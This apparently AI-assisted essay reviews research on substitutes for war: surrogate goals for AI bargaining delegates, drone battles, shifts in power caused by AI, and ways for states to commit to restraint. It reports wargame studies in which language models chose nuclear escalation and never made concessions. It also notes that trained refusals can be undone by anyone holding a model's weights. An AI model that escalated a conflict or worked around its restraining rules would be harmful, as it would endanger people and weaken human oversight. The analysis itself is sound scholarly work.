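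Fearon adds that some things are unpredictable for any forecaster. If a general picks the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, nobody else can predict it before the order goes out. A simulator could handle this by running the war many times with different tosses, since it only has to estimate each side's odds of winning. But nobody can check those odds. If one simulator gave A a 60 per cent chance of winning and another gave it 80 per cent, a win for A in a real war would favour the second simulator by only four to three. Telling them apart with confidence would take dozens of comparable wars.

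States could test some parts of a simulation in peacetime, such as how often a missile hits its target or how quickly troops can cross a river, but not whether an ally will keep its promise or a government will lose its nerve.

The more each side would lose by fighting, the less accurate the simulation has to be. Suppose the verdict divides the disputed stake in proportion to each side's simulated odds of winning. If each side would lose 10% of the stake's value by fighting, neither would gain by going to war instead of accepting the verdict, as long as the simulated odds are within 10 percentage points of the true odds. If each would lose 40%, the simulated odds can be off by up to 40 points.

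The verdict also has to convince a loser that started out confident. Suppose that B privately puts its chance of winning a war at 0.65, but the simulator's estimate is 0.4 and B is awarded that share of the stakes. If B's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the stakes, B will accept only if the simulation lowers B's estimate to 0.5 or less. B would therefore have to give the simulator's estimate at least 60 per cent of the weight, which is a lot for a simulator with no record of forecasting wars.

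### Language models as wartime leaders

A simulated war would need simulated leaders, and researchers have begun to put language models in that role. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in fictional crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

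On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told it was accidental.

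| Model | Wins against other models | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme, while Gemini chose its only one deliberately. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. According to *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) short summary of the study, when one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

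A simulated war would be distorted if its simulated leaders never conceded. Most real wars end in a deal, as Gartzke notes, and few continue until one side can't resist any longer. The simulation would favour whichever state would do better in a fight to the finish, even if a real war would have stopped much sooner.

The results also depended heavily on the scenario. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Either explanation would make it harder for two states to agree on a simulator, because each would want the model and scenario that suited it, and the choice could decide who won.

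Payne also scored how well the models predicted their rivals' next actions. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The models made some of their worst errors at the decisive moment. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted its ordinary moves well. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one.

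These scores measure how well models anticipate other models in an invented crisis. They can't show whether a model could predict human leaders, let alone the outcome of a war. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people directly. In 21 teams, 107 national security experts took part in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon on American ships, then had to respond after it misfired and killed Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated, simulated teams of experts facing the same choices, with 80 games for each version of the set-up.

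Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4, the more capable model, matched them on only eight. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 was more likely to take up a defensive position. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A simulator with that flaw could not represent the difference between a cautious president and a reckless one, which might decide how a real crisis ends.

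Newer models may imitate experts much better, but even a perfect match would show only that a model behaves as experts do in a game, where nobody's country is at stake.

### Battles without soldiers

States could avoid the need for a believable forecast by letting real machines fight. In *TASRA*, a survey of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) report the argument that countries could pit drones against each other to find out, without killing anyone, who would win a lethal war. They agree that this would be a major improvement on present-day war if it went no further. But they worry that drones able to win such a battle would be nearly capable of killing people in large numbers, and that the losing side might escalate.

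A drone battle tests real equipment, so nobody has to trust a simulator's assumptions about how well the equipment works. It also tests more of a state's strength than a fight between a few human champions does, especially if machines would do most of the fighting in a war anyway. According to Gartzke, a drone battle has the opposite weakness from the disintegration booths. It shows which side has the better machines but gives little evidence of how much either side is willing to suffer, because states use machines to avoid losing people.

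The loser can also build more machines. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A destroys B's drones, which raises its chance to 0.8, and the two agree that A will get 0.8 of the prize. B accepts its 0.2 because war is now worth only 0.1 to it. A year later B has replaced its drones and A's chance is back to 0.6. War is now worth 0.3 to B, more than its share under the agreement, so the verdict is no longer self-enforcing. To make it last, A would have to destroy the factories too, or keep B from using them, and the two states would then be in an ordinary war.

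B might accept the result for longer if it learned from the battle that it had a disadvantage it couldn't fix, for example that A's drones were better because A had far more industry behind them. If B lost because of a flaw in its software, it would learn to correct the flaw.

Gartzke expects a loser that cares about the dispute to look for other targets. If it can't beat the winner's machines, it can attack the winner's people, whom the winner has just shown it is anxious to protect. The winner is also tempted to attack other targets, because destroying machines may not persuade the loser to give up anything important. In 1991, weeks of one-sided bombing failed to make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait. A nuclear power that lost a drone battle would still have its missiles. Gartzke concludes that fighting between machines could settle only very limited disputes, in which the loser doesn't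 much mind losing.

### Whether cheaper fighting leads to more of it

Drones might make two states fight more often even if the states never agree to a drone battle, because smaller losses from war narrow the range of deals both would accept. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.5. If war would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the prize, A wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.4, so they can make a deal. If machines cut those losses to 0.03 each, A wants at least 0.57 and B at least 0.47. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so the same disagreement now leads to war.

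Gartzke expects automation to make the use of force more frequent and less decisive, and thinks wars will drag on because states that risk little by fighting reveal little about their determination. As a partial exception, a weaker state that expects to lose badly against machines may give way without fighting, so some places could become more peaceful while conflict moves elsewhere. Gartzke's early examples, American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen, show that a government can use force abroad with little risk to its own troops, but not how often it would have used force without drones.

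RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its prospects in a war and to mobilise more cheaply, which would make its promises to defend other countries more believable. Making war cheaper to fight would do less to deter an attack.

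The dissertation also examined public opinion in Russia and found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the idea that citizens will back a war more readily if robots fight it, at least in one country and one scenario. It doesn't show whether leaders would be more willing to start one, and Gartzke worries that drones let them do so without asking the public.

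## Replacing harmful threats with harmless ones

Drones could make war more frequent by making it cheaper. Researchers who study bargaining between AI systems have proposed a way to make failed talks less harmful without making them more frequent. A state would have an AI delegate bargain for it and treat some harmless event as if it were a serious harm. An opponent could then threaten the harmless event instead. The delegate would give way as often as before, so bargaining would still decide who gets what, but if the talks failed, the opponent would carry out only the harmless threat.

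### How a surrogate goal works

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research list kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Oesterheld then worked. Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice expects someone to extort money from her by threatening her life, so she adopts a strong wish to prevent any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Such spheres don't normally occur, so the wish doesn't interfere with the rest of her life. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses, she survives even if Bob carries out the threat.

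For example, state A might demand a fishing zone worth $20 billion to each side and threaten to wreck state B's power grid with a cyberattack if B refuses. The attack would do $100 billion of damage to B and cost A $10 billion, mainly through sanctions. B's delegate would give up the zone nine times in ten. Otherwise it would refuse, perhaps because it thinks A is bluffing, and A would attack.

B now has its delegate treat the destruction of $9 billion of A's own gold exactly as it treats an attack on the grid.

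| | Threat to B's grid | Threat to A's own gold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that talks fail | 10% | 10% |
| B's loss if they fail | $100 billion | nothing |
| A's loss if they fail | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| B's average loss from failure | $10 billion | nothing |
| A's average loss from failure | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

If A threatens the gold, B saves $10 billion on average and A saves $0.1 billion. B still loses the fishing zone nine times in ten, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion.

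### What the threatener has to gain and believe

A decides which threat to make, so threatening the surrogate must be at least as profitable for A as threatening the grid. Threatening the grid earns A $17 billion on average, which is 90 per cent of the zone's value minus the $1 billion average loss from failure. If A had to destroy $15 billion of gold, threatening the gold would earn it only $16.5 billion, and it would go on threatening the grid. Baumann adds that a surrogate that made threats less profitable might provoke punishment aimed at what the victim really values. But a surrogate that costs A too little makes threatening B more profitable.

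B may not know what price to set for the surrogate. A might privately expect an attack on the grid to cost it only $6 billion, in which case it would have no use for a surrogate that costs $9 billion. B could lower the price to $5 billion to be safe, but if the attack would have cost A $10 billion, B has weakened its own position more than it needed to. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting threats reliably and bargaining well. If B knew what the attack would cost A, a tiny concession would be enough.

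A also has to believe that the delegate really responds to the surrogate. If B is only pretending, the delegate will always refuse, and A will have destroyed its gold for nothing. With the numbers above, A has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the surrogate goal is genuine before it prefers to threaten the gold. Even if A lost nothing by destroying the gold, it would have to be at least 94 per cent sure.

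Such confidence is hard to establish because people usually infer what someone cares about from what they do, and a good surrogate goal has no effect on behaviour until a threat arrives. B could prove its sincerity by spending money to prevent the destruction of gold around the world, but that would waste some of what the scheme is meant to save. Baumann's preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

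### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*). This is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off as before, no matter how the delegates would have played the original game.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a delegate, who can send an army to demand the desert or hold back and defend the country's existing territory. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their delegates to raise no army and to choose only between sending a leader to demand the desert and making no demand. They would also tell the delegates to assign a clash between two unarmed leaders the same payoffs as the war. In each pair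 below, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates score it | Without armies, real value to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same scores in both games, so they should play both the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes.

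The argument rests on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the second assumption can fail when labels matter, for instance if an option's name makes it stand out to both delegates.

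Neither country has to estimate how likely war is or who would win it, so rivals who cannot agree on the odds of a weighted draw can still agree to replace the worst outcome with a better one. If both delegates played the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and they would clash once in 16 games. The change would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Both would still gain if the true chance of a clash were one in 100 or one in two.

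However, each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that sends an army against an unarmed rival gets 5 and its victim gets −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that both countries give their instructions publicly and that the delegates can't depart from them. The scheme removes the need to agree on the odds of war, but it requires a solution to the commitment problem.

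### Programs that read each other's code

The countries might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far computer programs could avoid this by reading each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the two defaults would clash, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. The programs then choose an outcome that is in both sets, or let the clash go ahead if there is none.

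In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, they don't meet and both sides get nothing. Each assistant can safely offer the third slot as a fallback, because the other side gets no more from it than it would by giving in, so the offer doesn't reward it for being stubborn.

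The main result generalises this. Under certain assumptions, each side is at least as well off using a program that accepts such fallbacks. Under the same assumptions, if both sides use such programs, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the meeting example, this guarantees each side a payoff of at least 1.

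For a war over a divisible prize, the theorem guarantees that neither side ends up worse off than if it had surrendered the whole prize. This adds nothing in the running example, where even war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and surrender is worth 0. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.9 instead of 0.1, war would be worth −0.3 to A and −0.5 to B, and the programs would avoid at least those losses. The theorem therefore matters mainly for catastrophic wars.

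The proof assumes that each program can read the other's code exactly and that both sides choose their programs independently. It also assumes that neither side expects the other to bargain harder against a program just because that program will renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since written that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves an opponent little to lose by making higher demands. The center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that reading code can also do harm, since it may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting.

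### Surrogate goals in language models

The first experiments with surrogate goals in language models appeared in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

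A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one, and never to the pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues estimated these rates from 20 answers per scenario, using models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
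2. Further training taught GPT-3.5 to answer both kinds of threat alike.
3. A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
4. The same procedure used a model specially trained for the translation step.

Training matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9 per cent, and the simple prompt by a little over 5 per cent when the model could reason first and more than 10 per cent when it could not. GPT-3.5 refused so many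 translations that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the last step in a fresh conversation because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it. Human officials would also be tempted to resist a threat they knew was harmless, and nobody can make them forget that it is.

The experiments tested only the side being threatened. No opponent chose between the two threats or had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine. The models could only give in or refuse, and every harmful threat had an obvious harmless counterpart. All the models were at least two years old when the results appeared. Newer ones would probably follow the procedure more reliably, but that wouldn't make a rival more willing to trust it.

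### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, searched for safe improvements in 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options for each player. In some versions, the delegates played a "token game", in which moves had no effect of their own and the two sides committed beforehand to a real action for each result.

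| What the two sides can commit to | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Changing the delegates' goals and options | 6.4% |
| The same, with payments between the sides | 12.1% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments help because the winner can compensate the loser, making an outcome that is better overall acceptable to both sides. Even so, the best method could help only one side in 33 per cent of all games and both sides in about 13 per cent. A state might refuse an arrangement that leaves it no worse off but strengthens its rival.

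An outside investor could make an improvement possible in almost any game where some outcomes are worse overall than others. The two sides would sell the investor a security that pays out if their token game ends in a clash, split the proceeds, and always take the best joint action in reality. Superpowers in a dispute would have to sell a security that pays out if their own talks collapse, and the investor would have to trust both of them to pay.

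Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real disputes would allow an improvement, since they don't reflect that rivals tend to want the same things. The comparison between methods is more informative, and suggests that rivals who can commit to payments have many more options than those who can only reprogram their delegates. All the methods assume binding joint commitments, which states find hard to make.

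### From software to governments

Governments would first have to let software decide when to make concessions. Trump and Xi seem to oppose this, at least in military matters. After their Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both wanted a human involved before any major military operation. A surrogate goal might be compatible with a human who only checks for malfunctions, but not with one who can reverse a concession.

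In the earlier example, B's delegate sometimes gives up a $20 billion fishing zone to stop A from destroying its own gold. B's government knows that destroying A's gold wouldn't harm B, so overriding the delegate saves it $20 billion. The only drawback for B is that A will threaten the grid next time, or perhaps later the same day. If A expects the override, it will threaten the grid from the start.

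B has a similar reason to distrust A. If the delegate refuses and A destroys its gold, A still wants the zone and can still attack B's grid. B gains from the scheme only if A gives up after the harmless threat fails.

A would also have to inspect the delegate, which raises all the problems of inspecting a rival's AI system. The inspection could also help A set its demands, because tests that prove the delegate responds to the surrogate also show how much pressure makes it give way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that don't require inspection because a rival can detect a breach by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm. Bobbesia could check by satellite whether Aliceland had raised an army, but it might discover the breach only when the army was already on its way.

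Baumann suggests, with some hesitation, that anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book may be a surrogate goal that people already have. A rival can believe in that anger without reading any code, and a government can't easily switch it off. But governments can't create such feelings at will, and people who see their flag burned are more likely to demand revenge than to concede.

### Whether the scheme would invite more threats

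Some threats are rare because carrying them out is illegal or would outrage other countries. Neither is true of destroying one's own gold, so a state that would not dare to attack B's grid might be willing to threaten to destroy its own gold. To prevent this, B's delegate should give way only to rivals who could threaten the real attack just as credibly. The delegate would then have to judge whether A would really attack the grid, and A has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness.

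B could also abuse the scheme by telling its delegate to give way to the surrogate threat only 70 per cent of the time, since failed talks no longer hurt it. A's average gain from threatening the gold would then fall from $17.1 billion to $11.3 billion, and A would go back to threatening the grid, which would still earn it $17 billion. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to accept such schemes only if taking part doesn't lead the other side to demand more, but it says that how to define and check this is still an open question.

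The order of decisions may matter too. If B adopts the surrogate goal first and then lets the delegate set its demands, the delegate will set them while still treating failed talks as a disaster. But a government makes many choices before any talks begin, such as which territory to claim and which rivals to provoke, and it would make them knowing that failed talks would do little harm.

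## Whether any verdict survives a shift in power

A verdict that suits both sides today may not suit one of them next year. Suppose two states, A and B, settle their dispute by a fair method that gives A 0.6 of the prize, because A would win a war six times in ten. B then makes rapid progress in AI, and its chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If each side would still lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, war is now worth 0.6 to B, while the verdict gives it only 0.4. B will demand more, whatever it promised earlier. A can foresee this and may fight while it is still stronger.

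### Powell's condition for war

Before B's rise, a verdict is self-enforcing if it gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Afterwards, A's chance of winning a war falls to 0.3 and the range falls to between 0.2 and 0.4. No verdict lies in both ranges, so none would last. If B's chance of winning rose only to 0.55 instead of 0.7, the later range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and a verdict that gave A between 0.5 and 0.55 would last. A would get slightly less than its present strength justifies, but it would have no reason to go to war.

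Each range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war, so the ranges stop overlapping once B's chance of winning rises by more than 0.2. Powell derived this kind of condition from what a rising state can credibly offer. B could try to prevent war by letting A have the whole prize until the shift. But afterwards B can get 0.6 by fighting, so A won't believe a promise of more than 0.4. If A fights at once, it can expect 0.5 permanently, and a patient state prefers that to having everything briefly and 0.4 from then on.

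Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period exceeds the value that the two sides save by avoiding war. For patient states, with costs counted as lasting shares of the prize, this means

Δ > a + b

where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning, a is what war would cost A now, and b is what it would cost B after the shift. Powell counts costs differently, as a fraction d of the prize that war destroys whoever wins, which gives Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the limit is 0.25 instead of 0.2, because a better chance of winning is worth less when there is less to win.

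The rule also applies to Fearon's two gunslingers. If A chooses to talk, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.75 to 0.45, a shift of 0.3.

Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that no concession they could accept would be enough, and they prepared to fight. Two states that demonstrated their AI to each other might likewise learn that one of them was about to pull far ahead.

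### Why speed matters

A slow rise is less dangerous than a sudden one because the rising state has longer to compensate its rival. Suppose that A values each year's share 10 per cent less than the previous year's. If the chance that B, the rising state, would win a war will jump from 0.4 to 0.7 next year, the most B can offer A is the whole prize this year and 0.4 of it in every later year. That is worth 0.46 a year to A, and fighting is worth 0.5, so A would rather fight. If B rose by the same amount in three equal yearly steps, it could offer A the whole prize for three years and 0.4 of it after that. This would be worth 0.56 a year to A, so the two could avoid war.

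The result depends on how far ahead leaders look. If A discounts the future by only 5 per cent a year, the three-year offer is worth just under 0.49 a year, and A fights after all. A government that thinks its country's survival is at stake will probably discount the future very little.

### Whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how AI might shift power unusually fast. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first state to achieve this might learn to locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to shoot down any missiles that survived an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "strategic monopoly", which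 they distinguish from a large military advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the lead matters more than who first crosses some threshold. A state a week behind would be in little danger. But a small lead could grow quickly once AI took over AI research, unless the other side kept stealing the leader's models. Even stolen models might not be enough for China, which has fewer chips to run them on.

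Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, because people who want the United States to race for it assume the same. They point out that this would require an extremely fast leap in military power, since a gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

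In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival. He argues that the attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could meanwhile add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker built a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities. Fearon thinks an AI would need something like mind control to overcome every defensive response.

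On this view, nuclear weapons have already weakened the link between a state's strength and what it can demand. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Better AI would give a state more weapons and wealth, but it wouldn't make it care more about what is in dispute.

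This protection is weaker when less is at stake. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and mentions that it might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A verdict on Taiwan could therefore fail even if China and the United States both remained safe from conquest.

Fearon's case against a reliable first strike is persuasive, since the defender has many ways to respond and needs only a few weapons to survive. It offers less reassurance about frightened leaders, who, as Mueller points out in the same collection, act on what they believe. Dwight Eisenhower weighed a preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1953, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Patell and Guest note that writers on AI disagree widely about how likely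 a preventive war is, with Burdette and colleagues near the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end. The Cold War cases favour the lower estimates, but only weakly, because a Soviet or Chinese bomb would not have left the United States defenceless.

### Which verdicts would last

Whether a substitute for war is worth trying depends largely on AI's military effects, which are disputed. The table below gives the shares for state A that would be self-enforcing before and after state B's rise. A's chance of winning a war starts at 0.6, and each side's cost of war is 0.1 unless the table gives another figure.

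| What AI does for B | Before the rise | After the rise | Shares that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its chance of winning to 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.55 |
| Raises its chance to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 | None |
| Raises its chance to 0.7, but nuclear risk makes war cost each side 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| Makes it certain to win at no cost | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 | None |

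If Fearon is right and war between nuclear powers stays ruinous, even the original verdict of 0.6 would last. The two states could then use an arbitrator, a simulation or a weighted draw between moderate outcomes, and would face the obstacles that earlier sections describe.

If B will gain a decisive strategic advantage, no substitute can help on its own. B could overturn any verdict later, so A would fight now if war was worth anything to it. Nuclear risk might not be enough to stop A. If A's losses from war were 0.35, war would still be worth 0.25 to it, while submission would be worth nothing. If its losses were more than 0.6, A would keep the peace, but only because it would rather submit than be destroyed.

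### Why expensive gestures don't prove restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to destroy its rivals, and they identify two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And even if a president promises sincerely, the people in charge may change their minds once they have the power to dominate everyone else, or be replaced by others whom the promise doesn't bind.

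States often prove they are serious by giving up something they can't get back, as when they mobilise troops in a crisis. Patell and Guest call this a sunk cost and show that it can't demonstrate restraint. Suppose the leading state would lose 1 in a preventive war. An aggressive leader would gain 3 by dominating its rival later, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. The restrained leader would give up at most 1 to prevent the war, but the aggressive leader would give up as much as 4, because peace also preserves its chance to dominate. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any gesture that a restrained leader would be willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

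Spreading the payments over several years doesn't help, because the leader still pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

A state can instead arrange to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. In the example, a penalty above 3 would deter even the aggressive leader. The rival wouldn't need to know which kind of leader it faced, because both kinds would behave the same way.

Patell and Guest doubt that public anger, the usual penalty for breaking a promise, would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but they might have no way to punish a state with overwhelming power. The United States could raise the penalty a little by requiring Congress to approve a first strike. Such a law would be hard to word, because an attack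 by AI systems might not involve members of the armed forces or last more than a week, and a 2014 bill covered combat operations that did both.

### Hostages, shields and obedient machines

A more concrete way for a state to commit itself is to place valuable property in escrow with a third party, which keeps it if the state breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest computing power, because a state can use chips remotely. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and run its models there. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money, the chips would never have to be returned, so the United States couldn't wait to get its deposit back before attacking.

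The paper lists several objections to its own proposal. A deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and one that looked large at first might become trivial as American AI improved. It suggests, half-seriously, that historical treasures would keep their value better. A state powerful enough to crush its rival might also be able to take the chips back. But the host could destroy them as soon as it detected an attack, so the United States would have to strike both places at once, which is harder than striking one.

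A second proposal is to build weapons that can only defend. The engineer Eric Drexler called these "active shields" in 1987. Such a weapon would determine on its own whether its owner was under attack, and fire only if so. Patell and Guest think rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction and that these weapons made up most of the arsenal. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace, would be easier to trust because it depends only on the missile's location and not on who started the war.

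The same technology could punish a first strike instead of preventing it. For example, a switch could cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American attack. The United States would then have to worry that a rival might trigger the switch with false evidence.

The United States could also train its AI to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers already publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they could add a rule against helping to conquer another country. Patell and Guest regard this as a useful signal even if people could get round it. Making it a guarantee would be much harder, because developers can't yet reliably make models refuse certain requests, and someone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training. Rivals would also have to be sure that there was no secret model without the rule.

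Two further problems would remain even if the training worked perfectly. A model that refused to plan a war might still invent a new material or engine that generals could use to fight one. It might also help to build a successor without the rule. One option is to require each model to pass the rule on to the next, but the same method could fix bad principles in place permanently and make it harder for people to correct a faulty AI.

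Probably none of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But a rival is unlikely to be certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose a rival would attack only if it put its chance of being destroyed above 30 per cent. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it were possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives the rival about a 38 per cent chance of being destroyed, so it attacks. If several modest measures lowered the last figure from 60 to 45 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 29 per cent, and the rival would not attack.

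### Keeping the two sides balanced

The states could avoid the problem of restraint by never letting either side get far ahead. Under Powell's condition, they could remain unequal as long as each shift in power stayed below the combined costs of war and was slow enough for their agreements to adjust. As one way to limit these shifts, Patell and Guest mention building devices into AI chips that would keep either country from turning a lead in AI into a military advantage. The devices might take several years to develop.

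Spying could have a similar effect without any agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States would gain little by racing to build superintelligence if China could steal the results. If China couldn't steal them, they argue, it would have more reason to attack.

A balance can also be too expensive to maintain. Powell recounts that Eisenhower believed in 1953 that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would push the country into war or some form of dictatorship. If A has 0.6 of the prize but must spend 0.15 of the prize's value every year to defend its share, peace is worth only 0.45 to A. A would do better to fight a war worth 0.5 if victory would end the need to arm. An endless race to match a rival's data centres could give a state the same reason to fight.

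### An agreement not to build superintelligence

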